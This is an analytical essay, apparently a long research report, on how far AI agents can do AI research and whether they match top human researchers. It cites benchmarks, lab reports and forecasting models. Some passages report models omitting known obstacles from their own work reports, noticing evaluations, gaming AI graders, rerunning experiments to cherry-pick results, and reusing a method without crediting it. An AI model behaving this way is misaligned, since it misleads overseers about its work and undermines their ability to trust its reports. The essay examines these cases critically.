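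The DeepSeek case suggests that frontier research isn't limited to a few famous people. It doesn't show that ordinary researchers are enough, since a little-known researcher can still be exceptional. Ho also points out that the biggest innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, which he takes as a sign of how much compute matters. But those companies also paid the most for talent, so the pattern would look much the same if talent were the main cause.

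### How quickly rivals reproduce an advance

If rivals can soon reproduce an advance, the people who made it may be less essential to the field than they seem. Epoch AI gives two examples. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several laboratories released reasoning models within months. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had one working in about two weeks.

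Researchers change jobs and gossip, and companies pick up clues from what their rivals publish. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to make others work hard on it. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched.

These delays limit how long a firm can keep an advance to itself. They are weaker evidence of how long the field would have waited without the original inventors, because the followers knew what to aim for and OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Two weeks or seven months is therefore more likely to be a lower bound on that wait than an upper bound.

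A team only modestly faster than its rivals can get all the credit for a field's advances. Suppose that each advance in AI builds on the one before, and that everyone learns of each advance as soon as it is made. If one team needs nine months to find the next advance and its best rivals need twelve, that team will be first every time and will be credited with every discovery. If its members all retired, the rivals would make the same advances, one every twelve months, so the field would progress 25% more slowly.

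If the brilliant team's employer kept each advance secret, however, rivals would have to discover it themselves before they could build on it. The company would pull further ahead with each advance, while the rest of the field would move no faster than if the team had never existed.

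## Which research tasks can AI systems now do as well as a professional?

People who expect a sharp change only when AI matches top researchers usually consider today's systems only as good as a competent researcher. Frontier laboratories have defined their own levels to get some warning before AI systems can improve AI without people. OpenAI defines one of its levels by comparison with a human professional.

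### The mid-career engineer as a yardstick

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to track in its models and what safeguards they require. One of the tracked abilities is AI self-improvement. Buntz reported in *OpenAI framework* (2025) that OpenAI was concerned that recursive self-improvement would bring a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D".

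The framework's April 2025 version has two thresholds for this ability. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if the model either was a superhuman research scientist or could produce a new generation of model, a step like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

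An AI system that only equalled the best human researchers would be well above the High threshold, which is set at the level of a mid-career engineer. It wouldn't be superhuman, so it would reach the Critical threshold only if it made AI progress about five times faster. The main dispute is whether it would do that.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document that sets out its safety tests, the company rates Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public, which leaves open whether an unreleased model got there earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the five tests behind the rating:

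- In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program for an OpenAI chip that must run a calculation faster than a reference version and give the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
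- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a machine learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the result against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz says Astra made a huge jump on NanoGPT, which he takes as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful. He wishes OpenAI had shown more curiosity about the scores that fell. He thinks the tests are enough to support the rating only when combined with what staff see in their daily work.

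In all five tests, someone else has chosen the problem and the result is easy to check. Such work is mostly the research engineer's half of the job. The tests therefore suit the High threshold, where the comparison is with an engineer, but a model could pass them all without being able to choose a worthwhile experiment. OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being tested, so its scores may differ from its ordinary performance.

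OpenAI also asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather work with the newest internal model or with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, and 27 chose the newest model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The question closely follows the definition of High, so OpenAI still seems to use the mid-career engineer as its standard.

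This is strong evidence that the model is more useful to a researcher than one such engineer, but it doesn't show that the model is as good an engineer. A researcher can start several agents at once, at any hour, and stop them when the task changes. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At that rate, the agents would be as useful as the engineer if an hour of an agent's work were worth 18% of an hour of the engineer's work (1/5.7).

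AI agents may not be cheaper than human help, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of a report on how its staff use AI, puts the median researcher's usage in October at $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay. Epoch AI's figure for junior researchers at OpenAI is about $350,000 a year, or roughly $1,400 per working day. OpenAI presumably pays well below the list price to run the agents, but it is still replacing one engineer's help with a large amount of computing.

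### How much work researchers hand over

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described this in March 2026 as a system that could take on tasks that would take a person a few days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said that experiments that used to take him a week of coding now took AI a weekend, but he would not let it design a complex system by itself.

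OpenAI declared on 6 September, in the first edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves people to specify the task and to step in when the work goes wrong, and it doesn't include a success rate.

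Much of the report is about how heavily staff use the agents. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher's usage came to more than $600 a day at list prices. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the agents' output for a typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December.

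That figure starts from a very low base, and growth is smaller in measures closer to a finished result. Code shipped per contributor rose to several times its level before 2025. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures.

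AI agents already seem to be replacing professionals at troubleshooting broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with this, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Researchers need working code, so they would probably have gone back to asking colleagues if the agents' answers had been poor.

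OpenAI used a scheme developed by Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Staff used agents more in all six phases between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and grew further, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

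The low share for planning is weaker evidence than it seems that AI systems can't plan. Planning takes few words compared with writing code, and people may keep it for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the outcome. The low share does show that, as of August, researchers were not giving AI systems much of the planning that supposedly sets the best researchers apart.

### How often the agents succeed

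The November report focuses on agents working alone. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement in September. A system that could do several days of work might be expected to finish one day's work more than about a third of the time. The most likely explanation is that the "intern" completes long tasks much more often when somebody corrects its course. In the September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

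The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
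| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The table doesn't show how close AI is to professional level on each task, because OpenAI's figures are for agents only. Agents succeed more often at monitoring than at inference code, but they could still be further from professional level at monitoring. An engineer with half a day to change a complicated serving system might also fail quite often. Watching a training run might be easy for anyone, because on most days nothing goes wrong. If a skilled person succeeded 99% of the time at monitoring and 40% of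 the time at inference code, the agents would fail 21 times as often as the person at monitoring but only 1.25 times as often at inference code.

Even an agent that usually fails can save time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it. The researcher spends half an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. If the instructions and checks take an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, which is slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

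The effort needed to check AI systems' work is very important, and some of the evidence on it is discouraging. TechRadar mentions that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In OpenAI's safety tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A human assistant who did this would need closer supervision than one who simply failed more often.

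It could also distort the success rates. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. He also found that most user feedback was negative, because the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what people are asking for. These impressions come from outside OpenAI, whose staff may have learned to give better instructions, but they are still a reason to treat an AI grader's verdicts on such a model with caution.

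### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

OpenAI warns that part of the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% may reflect a change in which tasks staff choose to delegate. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents complete half of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If 40% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn which tasks suit the agents and raise the share of easy ones to 91%, the success rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

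Sorting the tasks by how long they would take a person only partly solves this problem, since a three-hour job can be routine or baffling. But researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder work, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement. The September report suggests that this was happening at least until August, because higher-level and longer tasks made up a growing share of what staff delegated. New models also arrived during this time, so much of the improvement was probably real. A firmer answer would require giving the same set of tasks to each new model and to human engineers.

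OpenAI also uses "researcher" for every member of its research organisation, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. The 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks that an agent completes therefore includes research, engineering and support work, and the figure for research alone could be quite different.

OpenAI surveyed 101 members of its research organisation and asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the first answer would mean that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive.

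This figure is a rough conversion of a hypothetical answer, but it is far below what people claim when asked directly about their productivity. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR collected these answers through informal polls and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

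The two companies use different models, which may account for part of the gap, but how the question was asked probably matters too. Someone asked about productivity is likely to think of the tasks AI does well, whereas someone asked to give up colleagues has to consider everything those colleagues do.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic measures the work its AI does rather than asking for opinions. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

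Anthropic uses the word to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Infobae, not that Claude sets the direction. Anthropic calls this level AL4 on its scale of autonomy. None of the tasks it measured ran with full autonomy. The arrangement is roughly like giving an engineer a paragraph of instructions and looking in occasionally, so the index describes something closer to OpenAI's "research intern" than to a machine in charge of a research programme.

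The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI counts how many delegated tasks the agents finish, whereas Anthropic estimates a share of all its AI research and development. Agents could finish nearly every task people gave them and still lead only a small share of a company's work if people delegated few tasks.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If each new model rates more of the same work as something Claude can lead, the index will rise even though the work hasn't changed. The models might also miss the discussions in which people decided what the task should be. Such biases could shift the figure by several points in either direction, but only enormous ones could produce the whole rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

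METR's review is a partial outside check. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. People there told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as "AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

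This fits the index well, since a model could lead a quarter of the work without leading its most important parts. But readers have to take much of it on trust. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI research, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". The threshold is based on AI's effect on progress rather than on how models compare with a type of employee, so a company could cross it while its models still fell short of its best people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks, based on METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic has already crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes her and agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that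 Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its staff where the core ideas behind its recent models had come from. The researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) credited people with every core idea they named. AI models had helped put those ideas into practice.

Two months later, the same group gave a different account of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. For both models, researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

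These accounts are a few people's memories of conversations, and it is hard to divide credit between a researcher and an agent. A researcher who asks an agent for twenty suggestions and picks out a good one has supplied part of the insight. Researchers may also be reluctant to credit a tool with their best work, or eager to do so when their employer sells it. But the second researcher's story is fairly specific, and in it the agent fixes an idea that almost works, as a good colleague often does.

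The staff mostly criticised the agents' judgement. They said agents lacked research taste, and some complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that people had to review closely before using it at larger scale. They still thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

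## How good are AI systems at choosing problems and finding new ideas?

OpenAI's researchers think they still choose research directions better than their AI agents do, but they are judging their own skill. Other groups have started to check this, mostly by giving agents a research problem whose solution the agents can't have seen and examining their work.

On these tests, agents do worse than even competent researchers at open-ended research. They do much better when someone has defined success in advance and a computer can measure it.

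### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They ask an AI agent to answer the main question of a strong research paper that isn't public yet. The paper's own authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

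The team used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a top AI conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other develops a warning system for AI models that make predictions from tables of data. The system detects when new data differ too much from the old.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiment compute, and web access. It could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

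The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on the warning system 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But neither of these papers was close to acceptance, and both graders were confident in their scores.

The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but that didn't happen.

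The agents didn't lack ideas at the start, either. Both graders said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, the highest mark either paper received on any criterion.

The agents made mistakes in interpreting their early results. Within fourteen hours, the agent working on the warning system had considered and rejected six approaches after weak tests on artificially altered data. It had more than a hundred hours left, but instead of retesting any of them properly, it wrote a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

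Suppose, for example, that one of six ideas works, but a small test has only a 30% chance of revealing it. An agent that tests each idea once will miss the good one 70% of the time. If it then treats the failures as proof that nothing works, it will also mislead readers of its paper.

The personas agent made a similar mistake after a success. It had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but the first gave some positive results within five hours, and the agent never tried the other two.

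Feedback didn't help the agents much. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed serious flaws with many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also relied too much on the most lenient reviewing tool. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded one after another.

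The two agents stopped after spending $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues think the models are bad at judging how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

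Most of these are mistakes that a supervisor would expect to correct in a new doctoral student. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that today's systems are already competent researchers that lack only the talent of the best. The agents were excellent at engineering and had some reasonable ideas, but they were poor at managing a research project.

### How far to trust the result

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues did five runs, including two pilots, and they warn that other kinds of AI research might give different results. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. Blind reviewers might have graded the papers more favorably, but it seems very unlikely that they would have accepted either one.

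The core team is also known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They acknowledge that this doubt could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the logs, and they released most of their material so others could check. Their co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became fixated on their early conclusions.

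The agents had six days, much less time than the human authors had, but those that left more than half of their budget unspent probably wouldn't have done much better with another week. The requirement to submit a paper may have done more harm than the time limit, since an agent that had found nothing couldn't say so and stop.

The choice of model and software could also have affected the results, so the team repeated the warning-system project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Again, the agent's experiments were too weak and it made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly a hundred hours unused. It improved on the earlier runs by finding a real-world dataset to test its ideas on.

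### Trying to match a new training method

Whether a paper deserves acceptance is partly a matter of opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that uses a numerical score instead. The agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

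Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. The models started from a strong existing method and had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains that Sol had obtained improperly, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

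For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would score 53.5 on the generous reading and 51.5 on the stricter one. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying known methods.

Both models also reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones. Training results vary randomly, so even a useless method will look good if it is run often enough. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Both models acknowledged the problem in their working notes, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model.

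Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents reported negative results and dropped claims that would have made the paper more exciting. The task may explain the difference, since Epoch asked for a higher score and extra runs were an easy way to get one. Either way, a laboratory would need people to check the work closely.

Epoch then tried models trained on more recent data, which probably did know about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble making a good idea work, not just finding one.

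This is good evidence that AI systems can't yet automate this kind of research, but weaker evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher, because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded. Many human teams presumably tried to improve post-training around the same time and found nothing worth publishing, and some of them might also have failed to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours.

The models are also changing quickly, and Owen and Bye think the ones they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But newer models haven't obviously closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks were a sample of one research institute's work, though, and a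 model could fail them and still be good at inventing training methods.

### Measuring research taste directly

End-to-end projects test many skills at once, so they can't show how much of a failure comes from poor research taste. A more direct test is to ask a model to predict which untested ideas will succeed.

One early benchmark measures the success of research ideas by citations. Its creators took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. They removed the results, showed models pairs of the ideas, and asked which was more promising. They compared the models' overall ranking with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, and longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much.

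When Gemini was given the full introductions and methods sections, which often contain hints of the results, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The creators concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste but hesitated to call their taste worse than human.

That caution seems right, because the benchmark doesn't measure how well good human researchers would do. Citations are also a poor measure of an idea's quality. Famous authors attract more of them, as Merton's work on credit in science would predict, and the models couldn't see who wrote each paper. All three models are now about a year old.

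Anthropic tested a more everyday kind of judgement. It looked at work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

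Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% score doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than they do. The judge preferred Claude's suggestion in about 83 of these cases and found it no better than the researchers' poor choice in the other 46.

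Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher chooses badly and 20% when the researcher chooses well. If a fraction q of all choices are bad, its overall win rate is

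0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

which reaches 50% only when q is about 0.68. Researchers would have to make poor choices about two-thirds of the time before Mythos Preview did better than they did overall. Real decisions are not all clearly good or clearly bad, so this is only an illustration.

The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude's judgement improved within a few months. But with only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge was also a Claude model, which might favour suggestions similar to its own.

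The test also covers only small decisions within an investigation that someone had already chosen. A researcher can be very good at deciding what to check next and still spend a year on a problem that doesn't matter. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

### When a score can guide the search

Agents come up with much better ideas when they can use a numerical score to see which ones work. In another experiment, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

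Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The agents found methods that worked much better, but they had far more working hours than the two researchers, so this doesn't show that they had better ideas per hour.

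Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports a similar success. It gave an agent 11,000 hours of chip time to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that works with images and text. The agent's mixture raised the model's score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's staff had used more than 200,000 hours of chip time on experiments to find the earlier mixture. The agent could build on their findings, but it also ran experiments to challenge some of them and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks.

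These agents didn't have to judge when they had answered a vague question well enough, which the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do. If an idea lowered the score, these agents could drop it and try another.

But many of the gains from this kind of search are small. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. They entered the part of the contest where the aim was to reach a set level of performance in fewer training steps. After about 10,000 runs, the record fell from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement.

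By comparison, human researchers cut training time in the same contest by 21% in October 2024 when they introduced a new optimiser called Muon, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. The comparison favours the humans because the contest was only a few months old then and large improvements were easier to find.

METR used the contest to compare the costs of human and AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would increase speed by about 4%. With budgets of up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an increase of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models produced no real gain.

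The agents started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so even skilled humans might have needed more than $2,500 for the next 1%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable but that many weren't very original, though he praised one clever optimisation from GPT-5.5.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

The most striking claims that AI systems can make original discoveries come from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to solve it, so a correct proof would be strong evidence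 of originality.

The Clay institute considers a solution only after a suitable journal has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. OpenAI's claimed proof therefore can't meet these conditions before autumn 2028, even if it is correct.

If the proof holds, AI systems can already outperform top researchers at some kinds of creative work. The proof wouldn't show that they can choose good problems, because people had picked this one long before. It also doesn't show how the system found the answer. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that many people attribute the result to a large swarm of agents working in parallel. Naam doubts that running more agents helps much with the hardest problems.

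A swarm is particularly useful in mathematics because proofs are easier to check than most research. Programs such as Lean can verify every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, so an AI system can make many wrong guesses as long as it also makes a right one. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to judge thousands of failed attempts.

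In AI research, an experiment can make a bad idea look good. If agents proposed 1,000 changes to a training method and ten were real improvements, small experiments might detect eight of the ten. But if random variation also made 5% of the other 990 look good, the laboratory would have about 50 false positives, and only about one in seven of its 58 promising results would be real. It would have to pay for further experiments to find out which, whereas a proof checker can reject every invalid proof at almost no cost.

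Repeating each experiment would remove most of the false results, but it wouldn't show whether an improvement holds in larger models. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents developed for supervising stronger models scored 97% in the experiment but didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

Some evidence suggests that mathematical ability doesn't carry over evenly to other tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. The same model failed to match SDPO even though it seemed to remember the method. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used a different, unreleased model for the Navier–Stokes result.

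AI systems could still speed up AI research a great deal if most of it is the routine scaling and fixing that Clark describes. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology, two of them expect quick progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress overall.

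The boundary between the two kinds of work could also move. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected bad papers that the agents couldn't fix. If AI systems can reliably recognise good research before they can produce it, developers could use the systems' verdicts as a score for training better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers in their study were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

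## How much faster would a laboratory go if all its researchers matched its best?

If an AI system learned to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best person at a frontier laboratory, the effect on progress would depend on how much that judgement speeds up research. Nobody has measured this directly, so forecasters have asked researchers for their opinions and built models around the answers.

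The most detailed of these models is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how quickly progress would follow. One of its milestones, the "superhuman AI researcher", is very close to parity with top researchers. An AI system reaches it if it can fully automate coding and would give one of today's leading laboratories as much research taste as it would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. Despite the milestone's name, the system's taste need only equal the best human's.

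### From better choices to faster progress

In the model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a laboratory gets through (its throughput), and research taste determines how much it learns from each one:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has a taste of 3.7. If all the researchers at a laboratory rose from the median to that level, the laboratory would get 3.7 times as much research out of the same code and chips.

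Amdahl's law doesn't limit this gain the way it limits the gain from faster thinking. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time, progress could more than double, because each experiment would be more valuable.

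The 3.7x speedup applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that about half of current AI progress comes from growth in training compute. If training compute kept growing at its current rate, overall AI progress would be (1 + 3.7)/2, or about 2.4, times as fast.

Under the model's assumption that ideas get harder to find, the faster pace also wouldn't last by itself. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one take 25% more effort. A laboratory that became 3.7 times as effective overnight would then be back to its old pace after about six doublings, unless its researchers improved again or it got more compute. It would still be far ahead of where it would have been without the jump in researcher quality.

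A real laboratory already has some excellent researchers, so it has less to gain than one staffed entirely by median researchers. The model uses a lognormal distribution of taste, in which most researchers are fairly close to the median and a few are far above it. It treats the laboratory's overall taste as the simple average of its researchers' taste, which is about 1.10. Raising everyone to the top level would then multiply the laboratory's taste by 3.7/1.10, or about 3.4.

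Part of that gain would come before AI systems matched the best researchers. In the model, they replace whichever researchers they surpass. An AI with median taste would replace the bottom half of the staff and raise the average by about 12%. The gain would be about 1.5x at one standard deviation above the median and 2.2x at two. The last step, from 2.2x to 3.4x, is large, but the model has no threshold at the level of the best human.

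### Where the 3.7x comes from

The model's developers used a survey of twelve people, and they warn against relying on it heavily. They could use the answers to compare the top researcher with the median researcher and with one at the 90th percentile, and so check whether each standard deviation of ability makes about the same difference.

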